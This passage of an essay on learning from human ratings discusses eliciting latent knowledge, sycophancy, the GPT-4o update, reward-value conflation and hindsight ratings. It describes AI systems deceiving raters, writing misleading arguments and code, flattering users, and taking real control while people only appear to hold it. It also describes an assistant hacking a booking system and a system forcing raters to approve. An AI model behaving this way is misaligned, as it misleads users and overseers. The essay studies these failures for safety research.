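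Raters might instead reward the system for keeping people in control, so that people could correct mistakes later. But raters can see only whether people appear to be in control. To tell whether the control is real, they would also have to know whether those people receive accurate information and whether their instructions are carried out faithfully. If ratings reward the appearance of control, a powerful optimiser gains by taking real control while people still appear to have it. Raters could look ahead to when people try to use their control, but they would then have to judge whether people got what they wanted. That amounts to rewarding good outcomes directly, which Christiano also considered unworkable because people would have to evaluate a whole world in the far future from what appears on a screen.

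The argument assumes that faking a result is easier than achieving it and that the search is powerful enough to find the fakes. Christiano strongly suspected the second but did not claim to have proved it. Whether the first holds depends on the case. Faking the taste of clean water for a whole city would be very hard, but a reassuring forecast of the pipes' condition in twenty years takes no more effort to produce than an honest one.

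### Predicting an answer and reporting a fact

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the worry about recordings into a research problem. It describes an automated vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would judge best. That sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering, since the tampering explains the footage. The researchers want to train an extra component, the *reporter*, to use this internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

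People can supply reliable answers only in simple situations, so the training data come from those. Two very different reporters would fit such data:

- A *direct translator* converts the model's internal information into the terms of the question. If the model represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at a point inside the vault.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as the answer.

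The two reporters agree whenever people judge correctly, so they have the same loss on training data without mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training then doesn't favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes. The reporters give different answers once the tampering is good enough to fool a person, because the simulator then answers that the diamond is safe.

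Labelling mistakes make the simulator fit the training data better than the translator, when the two would otherwise fit it equally well. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and misleading footage causes them to get 100 wrong. The simulator matches all 10,000 answers and the translator matches only 9,900, so the translator has the higher loss even though it is more truthful.

More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding sensors to guard the diamond against the system meant to protect it. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions, describes the idea of rewarding reporters that answer differently in two situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. This would count against the human simulator, which has to give the same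 answer in both. But a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant detail.

A rating predictor is a human simulator by design, so its correct output for "postpone and publish reassuring reports" is the rating that reassured residents would give, even if the same network contains accurate information about corrosion. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying around 2015 that a robot told to clean a room would not realise that people care about a house of cards standing in it. Her concern now is that developers can get this information from a language model but have no dependable way to make it the target of training, so they train on a reward learned from feedback instead. In her example, a user asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's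 name on someone else's reservation, and the user sees a booking and gives a thumbs up.

Dragan thinks asking the model what people want is a promising alternative, but found the answers unstable. When prompted for an explanation, a model rejected making people merely think they were happy, but it endorsed doing so when prompted for only a yes or no.

### How dangerous are systematic errors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, lists biased human ratings among his reasons. He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. A system that perfectly learned and maximised the ratings would seek out the cases people most overrate, and he expects the result to be fatal. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong between Eli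 Tyre and John Wentworth, examines this claim.

A reader of the dialogue gives an example of such an error. The reader expects that most people, if asked for the most that society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, would say no sum is too high. Nobody runs a hospital that way, but a system that maximised ratings based on that answer would spend the entire health budget on one child.

Tyre asked why a predictor that is slightly wrong in a known direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth agreed that small errors are fine if they are small everywhere, which fits the earlier result that regret is at most twice the largest error. But he thinks human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations, and that milder errors occur in everyday life. He recalls theme-park visits where he spent 95 per cent of the time in queues, but queues make up only about 30 per cent of his memories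 of the visits. A strong optimiser would reach situations where the errors in human ratings are far larger.

Tyre also suggested static ratings, in which people would score a fixed collection of outcomes from news reports or fiction. They would never see the system's own output, so they couldn't reinforce deceptions that fooled them. On reflection, Tyre found that the system would still learn to exploit the reward model trained on those ratings, as it would have exploited a person. Static ratings do prevent the system from practising on live raters or changing their opinions. But if people who scored old council plans gave confident wording 20 points too many, the predictor will add 20 points to any confidently worded plan, and a system trained on its scores will learn to write that way.

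Tyre imagined using a trillion descriptions of happy and unhappy people to teach an AI the concept of happiness that people have in mind. Wentworth expected a capable model to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels. But whenever happiness and the ratings differ during training, following the ratings earns more reward, so training favours a system that pursues high ratings. Outside training, such a system might force the raters to press the approval button.

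Tyre objected that raters would penalise that behaviour in simulated tests. Wentworth answered that a system that accurately understood its training would behave well in a simulation because the real raters outside it would disapprove of bad behaviour, but would lose this reason once it could control those raters. Tyre was not fully persuaded, because a system might learn simple rules such as "don't hurt people" before it could model the rating process, and might keep them afterwards.

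Wentworth points out that Yudkowsky's claim applies only if a system optimises hard for ratings, and training on labelled examples might not produce such a system. The bias calculation supports the first half of Yudkowsky's argument, that a perfect predictor learns systematic errors. The fatal outcome also depends on how large those errors become and how single-mindedly the system pursues ratings, and the dialogue doesn't resolve either question. Tyre and Wentworth agreed that all-knowing raters would mostly remove the problem, since their ratings would match what people want.

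### Training that makes mistakes harder to spot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

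The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general comparisons of chatbot replies. The programming task rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
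|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. For the last column, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. The evaluators did not try less hard after training either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on programs after training, 558 seconds against 540. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students relied on their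 own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never received the passage. If a policy cannot find the right answer and its reward model cannot recognise it, the policy can raise its score only by sounding better. In the re-run, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

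Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, but had stayed near 50 in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming training. They did find that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

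*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the design on the grounds that many training systems cut off long inputs and real raters don't have time to check long documents. But the original paper mentions neither restriction and presents its set-up as standard practice, so its figures are weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. They are better evidence about training when neither the policy nor the reward model can tell whether an answer is right. Ratings of a twenty-year pipe plan are closer to that situation than to the repaired experiment.

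More recent studies also find that people accept plausible mistakes, though they don't compare models before and after training. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged three chatbots' answers to problems about digital circuits. On the seven problems where no chatbot matched the official solution, 68 per cent of the students' judgements marked a wrong answer as correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged AI answers that were right half the time. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when participants had read only an argument in favour, and lowest when they had read points for and against. Developers can therefore affect the errors in the ratings by changing how answers are presented.

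### How a slight bias grows

People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and models trained on their preferences often become *sycophantic*, affirming a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training enlarges the bias. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by

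e^(score / τ),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and raters mildly prefer replies that affirm it, choosing them over replies that correct it 55 per cent of the time. A perfectly fitted predictor then scores the affirming reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If τ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of affirming the belief by e^4, or about 55. A model that affirmed it in 10 per cent of its replies before training would do so in about 86 per cent afterwards.

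Shapira and colleagues show that, for a small amount of optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average predicted score than the others. Such gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. To correct this, they subtract a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies. Among policies that don't become more sycophantic, the corrected one is closest to what training would otherwise have produced. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 keeps the share of agreeing replies at 10 per cent.

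This works for a bias that somebody has already identified and can detect in a reply. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for another bias, which comes from shifts in the raters' state. Training could amplify this bias in the same way.

### Correcting for the raters' mistakes

If the city knew its residents' biases, it could subtract them from the ratings. Suppose residents rate repairs at 55, which is 25 points below the true value of 80. If the city believed the bias was 20 points, it would correct the rating to 75 and miss the true value by only 5. But the city can't work out the bias from the ratings alone, because a true value of 55 with no bias would produce the same ratings.

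*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how such mistakes carry over when a system infers people's goals from their actions. The system needs a model of how people act on their goals, and commonly assumes that they are more likely to choose better actions. Real people differ from this model because, for example, they are short-sighted or have false beliefs about how the world works.

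In the worst case, a tiny difference between how a person behaves and how the system assumes they behave can lead it to infer a badly wrong goal. Take any set of observed actions on a continuous scale and any limit on that difference, however small. There is a possible person whose behaviour stays within the limit in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the observed actions while leaving almost identical actions improbable. They consider such a person unlikely to exist in practice.

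A milder result holds if the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the goal's parameters, so that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, and halving the divergence halves that limit. Roughly, the condition rules out people who prefer chocolate to vanilla but switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. The researchers describe one simple navigation problem where the condition fails. In their experiments, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the inferred goal. These experiments used small grid worlds and a Moon-landing game, with simulated biases and real human play.

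These results give some reason to think that better models of human error will help. But Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single goal. Ratings of pipe plans don't do that if nobody can separate the residents' bias from their values. Hong and colleagues also measure error in the inferred goal, and they warn that in some environments a small disagreement about goals leads to a large difference in results.

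### Better conditions for rating

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on human oversight of AI, argue that human judgement is indispensable because people are by definition the source of information about human values. In their view, an AI's action does not accord with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They accept that people can misjudge their own values when they lack time, expertise or a reason to think carefully. They propose improving those conditions by choosing raters from varied backgrounds, giving them time to deliberate and incentives to reflect, and in some cases providing help from AI.

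They sketch how people might write a set of principles for an AI in this way. Selected and trained participants would first discuss a series of questions. An AI would turn their answers into draft principles and show what these imply in particular situations. The participants would then criticise the draft, and the AI could challenge criticisms that contradicted earlier answers. Disagreements would help reveal values and exceptions that the participants had not mentioned.

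A commenter named Charlie thinks this plan is doomed because people are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can change with the books they have read or how someone frames an argument. Snap judgements may also be part of what they value. Charlie would rather have an AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. Such an AI could predict what a committee would decide, and if the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet.

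Bridgers and colleagues ask how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting people. They also expect to need continuing human input because values change. They make a convincing case for checking predictions with people, but an accurate prediction of the committee's judgments would still copy any mistake the committee makes.

A rating usually combines a value judgement with a factual one. Only the residents can say how much disruption they would accept to avoid burst mains, but how soon the mains will burst depends on the metal and soil. Better rating conditions can correct factual mistakes when the information exists. In the reading experiment, evaluators given more than three minutes could have found the answer in the passage. But residents rating a pipe plan cannot look up what will happen over the next twenty years, however long they deliberate.

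## Ratings given before the consequences are known

Someone who rates a pipe repair today judges both the repair itself, including the dug-up streets and higher bills, and its probable results, such as fewer burst mains in fifteen years. Because the rating is a single number, it doesn't show how much the forecast contributed. *Foresight approval* is a rating of this kind, based on expected rather than observed results.

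If raters wrongly forecast a policy's consequences, a model that accurately predicts their ratings reproduces the mistake, as it does any other bias they share. A correct forecast can also cause problems, because raters may rate a step highly for what it will lead to, and training may then treat the step as good in itself.

### Means and ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

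Reinforcement learning has separate terms for the two. The *reward* of a state is how good it is to be there for one moment. The *value* of a state also counts everything that is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues define it as the expected sum, from that state onwards, of

reward at each moment − best achievable average reward,

assuming that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A visit to the dentist has a low reward and a high value.

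A rating predictor is supposed to learn rewards, because reinforcement learning itself works out what each state leads to. If the raters have already counted the future in their answers, the learned reward is a mixture. Marklund and colleagues say that it *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant,

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value.

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the predictor has learned only value.

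### How a small credit can ruin a policy

The main example in the paper has three states, which we can call the waiting room, the stepping stone and the goal. Each turn in the waiting room has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave has, say, a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding each turn, so it waits 100 turns on average. It then reaches the stepping stone, where each turn has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a reward of 20 and sends it back to the waiting room on the next turn.

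The best policy always moves on. A full round takes 102 turns on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.19 per turn.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct for the waiting room and the goal, but assigns the stepping stone 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal.

| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Never leave the waiting room | 0 | 0 |
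| Stay on the stepping stone | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the stepping stone and stays there forever. Its true average is −1, the lowest of any policy in this example, and it would have done better by never leaving the waiting room.

Whether the agent stays on the stepping stone depends partly on the length of the wait. A full round earns 21 in learned reward and staying earns 1 per turn, so staying earns more if a round takes more than 21 turns, which means a wait of more than 19. With a wait of 100 turns, any credit above about 0.2 is enough to keep the agent there. A credit of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and the failure begins at a β of about 0.06.

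Marklund and colleagues prove that with these three states, any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, leads to a learned reward whose optimal policy has a true average of −1, provided the goal is worth enough and the wait is long enough. For a β of at least 0.1, their proof uses a wait of more than 30 turns and a goal worth more than 900. These figures are sufficient but far from necessary, since the policy in the table already fails with a goal worth 20.

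### Where the credit comes from

The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that a rater adds up the rewards within each clip and prefers the clip with the higher total. Marklund and colleagues consider a rater who also counts the value of the state in which the clip ends. This seems natural for short clips, since someone watching a robot for two seconds thinks about where it is heading.

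Suppose both clips in each pair show a single move from the same starting state. The reward for the starting state is then the same in both, so the rater's preference depends only on the value of the state each move leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the standard method learns the value of each state, up to a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the example, compared with the waiting room, the stepping stone would score 18.6 points higher and the goal only 19.8 points higher. The agent would then stay on the stepping stone even if the goal were worth as little as 1.02. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

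The raters in this example correctly see that the stepping stone leads to the goal, and the predictor fits their answers perfectly. But the raters give credit on the assumption that the agent will move on, and the agent can collect that credit every turn without moving on.

Whether this matters therefore depends on how the ratings are used. If a city chooses a plan only once, it needs a rating that combines present costs with later benefits, provided the forecast is right. The danger arises when a system adds up ratings over time. Suppose residents rate the council's work every year, and they rate a survey of the pipes highly because it is the first step towards repairing them. A system that maximises the sum of the yearly ratings might commission a survey every year and never repair the pipes.

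Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make a situation vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

The city meets both. It renews its network perhaps once in a generation but can pay for a survey every year, and a survey alone costs money without repairing any pipes.

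### A ladder and a therapist

Something similar happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 on a learned reward, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect reward on the top rung indefinitely, but it could reach the goal only once because finishing the level ends the game.

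They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for much longer. A predictor trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts would probably reward the short exercises. The rewards end when a cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could score highest by repeating the short exercises forever. A responsible company would notice and correct this, but the therapist might then pursue another intermediate goal.

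The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely fit their exact definition, and leave a more general theorem to future work. Still, the example shows that credit for sensible steps can do more than encourage an agent to work as a person would.

One remedy is to change the assumption about how people choose. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a model in which a rater's preference depends on the rewards within a clip plus the value of its final state. Developers fit separate reward and value functions to the comparisons and can then train the policy on the reward function alone. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and that even a slight remaining mixture can be harmful.

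Designers can also reward progress instead of position, using a method that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The agent might gain 2 points when it reaches the stepping stone and lose them when it leaves. Staying there earns nothing extra, so the best policy is still to move on.

### Disaster relief and prevention

Voters in an election rate a government before most of the consequences of its policies have arrived. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training, had no effect on votes on average.

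Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents more than 7 dollars of damage within one election cycle and about 15 dollars in total. The government has nevertheless spent far more on relief. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) estimates that 3 per cent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness, though other estimates of the imbalance are less extreme.

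Impatience cannot easily explain all of this, because nearly half of the estimated benefit arrives within one election cycle. Healy and Malhotra suggest several other reasons. Most relief reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness spending mostly funds things that everyone shares. Journalists cover dramatic relief efforts more than routine preparation. The president who funded a flood wall may have left office before it stops a flood, and voters cannot see the damage it prevented.

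Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that votes do not directly measure what people want. They surveyed large national samples of Americans and found that most wanted more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and favoured candidates who supported it. Support held up when respondents considered higher taxes or cuts to other programmes, and when they read arguments for putting relief first. Many respondents brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it. Ballot measures on prevention were also as likely to pass as other ballot measures, which suggests that people don't merely say they support it.

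Gilens and colleagues think voters may not hear about prevention spending. If so, the election results reflect what voters noticed as well as what they valued. A predictor trained on those results would correctly learn that preparedness wins no votes, while one trained on the survey answers would correctly learn that most people want it. Both could have a low prediction error, yet they would lead to opposite policies.

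A city that wants to use predicted ratings therefore has good reason to ask people about clearly described plans instead of inferring their views from votes. The surveys are also evidence against the assumption in the pipe example that residents would rate the repair lowest. People who understand what a repair prevents may well support it, though their support may drop once the work disrupts their own street.

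Voters' expectations about how well a policy will work may also explain some of the difference. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, a study of Malawi, Hartmann (2023) proposes that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but expect preparedness to work less well. If so, better evidence about what works could change voters' ratings without changing their values.

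### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This change and several others, such as better use of the model's memory of past chats, had each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

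Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

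The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which show whether people like a model now. Such a trial can confirm that training has raised approval, but not whether approval still tracks what is good for people. The expert testers gave the only warning based on a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI gave it less weight.

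In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It called its explanation an early assessment and has not published figures that separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, so the episode is better evidence about the tests than about the exact cause. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because anyone could read the replies, but a city that postponed repairs because of a similar mistake might not notice for years.

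### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how people rate flattering advice and how it affects them. They first tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case they chose, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

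Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares the supportive replies with the critical ones.

| Outcome | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
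|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher. After discussing a real conflict, they were also 13 per cent more inclined to use the supportive chatbot again for similar questions. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. Participants trusted a reply less if the researchers said an AI wrote it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

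Training on these quality ratings would favour the supportive reply. It could also turn even a mild preference into a large change in behaviour, as the earlier calculation about sycophancy showed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same study that, for the live chats, they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from condemnation. The researchers also measured people's intentions shortly after the conversation and did not follow up on the relationships. Some people who felt less inclined to apologise may have had good reason, particularly in the live chats, which dealt with ambiguous conflicts. The results are strong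 evidence that people's ratings favour advice that makes them less willing to make amends, but weaker evidence about how that advice affects them in the long run.

### Asking again after the results

The obvious remedy is to collect *hindsight ratings*, which people give after seeing the real or simulated consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a training method based on such ratings, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

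Their main test was an online shop in which a chatbot advises customers. The chatbot can see the price and features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. The researchers score the outcome as follows:

- A customer who buys nothing gets 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1.
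- A customer whose purchase has the feature gets the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so 1 is the best possible score.

If the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, a customer who is 90 per cent convinced expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and expects 0. A customer who rates the chatbot at this point therefore rates the lie higher. After the television arrives without 8K resolution, the lie scores −1 and the truth scores 0, so a customer rating in hindsight rates the truth higher.

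Because waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate them. In most of their experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played a customer who decided what to buy, learned something about the result and then compared the chatbot's service with another chatbot's. They collected 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller models as shop assistants. After the purchase, the customer learned only part of the relevant information in one version and all of it in another.

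Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but lowered the true score to below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. The same pattern appeared when the chatbot recommended restaurants or university courses.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. People who bought nothing received no new information. Buyers also decided whether to keep or return the product, which measured how many regretted their choice.

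| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the results. These early ratings correlated significantly with the true score for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

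### What a simulation can correct

Foresight approval depends on what the rater believes after talking to the chatbot, and the chatbot can change those beliefs. In Liang and colleagues' design, a simulator predicts the consequences without seeing the conversation. The simulator may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot make the predictions more favourable by misleading the rater, which removes one important incentive to deceive.

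Showing people simulated results doesn't make the simulation accurate. Suppose a city's simulator assumes that old pipes corrode at half the real rate. Residents who see its results will rate postponing pipe work too highly, and a search through many plans may find the ones whose results the simulator overestimates the most. When ratings depend on simulated results, the system can also raise its ratings by making those results look good, which can lead to reward hacking again.

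The shop is also an easy case because the chatbot already had the crucial fact, whether a television had 8K resolution, and the simulator only had to reveal it. The results of a pipe plan can't be looked up this way, since they depend on twenty years of weather, maintenance and budgets. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. Their experiment strongly supports hindsight ratings where the consequences are easy to establish, but it doesn't test them on long forecasts.

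### Early signals of a late outcome

Another approach is to measure the later outcome in past cases and learn which early signals predict it. In statistics, a *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome, and a *surrogate index* combines several surrogates into one prediction of that outcome. A medical trial might use a change in tumour size as a surrogate for survival. For a city, the early signals might include leaks, water pressure and repair spending in the first two years of a plan.

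The city would collect records from places that adopted their plans at least twenty years ago. It would then fit a model that uses the signals from the first two years of each plan to predict the network's condition after twenty years. For a new plan, the city could measure the same signals for two years and use the model's prediction without waiting another eighteen years.

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, applied a similar idea to recommending podcasts on Spotify that people would keep listening to. They measured success by the number of days on which a user engaged with a show during the 59 days after a successful recommendation. Waiting for the full count would delay learning by about two months, but counting only the first days might favour shows that people soon abandon.

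Their model learns from earlier shows how engagement on each day relates to engagement on the others. As data on a new show arrive, it updates its estimate of the final count and of how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose earlier shows averaged 2 days of listening in the first week and 10 days in total, and each extra day in the first week went with 4 more days in total. If a new show averages 3 days in the first week, the simplest prediction is

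10 + 4 × (3 − 2) = 14 days.

With only a few listeners, the high average could be luck, so the model moves the prediction back towards 10. If the first-week average varies between shows with a variance of 0.25, and individual listeners vary around a show's average with a variance of 4, then with 16 listeners the variance due to chance is 4/16 = 0.25. Differences between shows then account for half the total variance, so the prediction is 10 + ½ × 4 = 12 days. With 1,600 listeners it is almost 14.

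The system must also decide which shows to recommend while it is learning. For each show, it draws a random value from the range that the data make plausible, then recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain estimates therefore get a chance, and the system drops clearly worse shows before their 59 days are over. McDonald and colleagues report that a few days of data were enough to predict the full count accurately. Their method also found good shows much faster than methods that waited for the full count or relied on short-term signals.

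### When early signals mislead

The two main assumptions behind a surrogate index are that the early signals capture every way the choice of policy affects the later outcome, and that the relation between signals and outcome is the same for the new policy as in the past data. McDonald and colleagues cite work by Prentice and by Athey and colleagues that states such conditions formally.

In the podcast study, the final count is the sum of the 59 daily signals, so anything that affects the count must also affect at least one of the signals. The model still has to predict the days it hasn't seen, which works if new shows resemble earlier ones. The researchers could check this because thousands of listeners can complete a 59-day period every year.

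Pipes are a harder case. Suppose records show that towns with few leaks in the first two years usually had sound networks twenty years later. A new plan fits cheap clamps over the leaks but does nothing about corrosion. The model predicts a sound network because there are few early leaks, but the pipes continue to decay. With the clamps in place, few leaks no longer indicate that the pipes are in good condition. Adding a measure of corrosion would fix this particular mistake, but the city would have to know that it needed one.

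Most plans in the records probably weren't designed to improve the early signals, but a search for the best predicted outcome may favour plans that improve the signals without improving the pipes.

The choice of outcome also matters. McDonald and colleagues count each day of engagement equally and treat the total as a sign of long-term satisfaction. But someone might listen to a show every day out of habit and later wish they hadn't, so even a perfect forecast of engagement over two months would not necessarily predict satisfaction.

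### Consequences beyond the data

Hindsight ratings and surrogate indices can both extend the period that training takes into account, but only where there is evidence about later results. To learn how early signals relate to the state of a network after sixty years, a city would need records of plans from at least sixty years ago. Those plans used different materials, under different patterns of demand and weather. A new kind of policy, such as having an AI system maintain the network without human engineers, has no such record.

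A simulation that runs past the end of the data is another forecast, though it may be better than a resident's, particularly if engineers have tested its physical assumptions. People who rate the simulated results still haven't seen what the policy does, so their ratings are only as reliable as the simulation.

Some people affected by a policy can never rate it. Suppose postponement leads to floods that drive 30 of every 100 residents out of the city. Those who leave would rate the policy 10, and those who stay rate it 70. The average across both groups is 52, but a survey of the remaining residents gives 70. With enough effort, the city might trace the people who moved away, but it can't survey those who have died. A policy with effects over sixty years will also affect many people who aren't yet born when the council decides.

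A predictor could estimate how future residents would rate a policy, perhaps from simulated accounts of their lives. But those residents will not have rated the policy when the council has to choose, so nobody can measure the prediction error at that point.

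## When the system influences the people whose ratings it predicts

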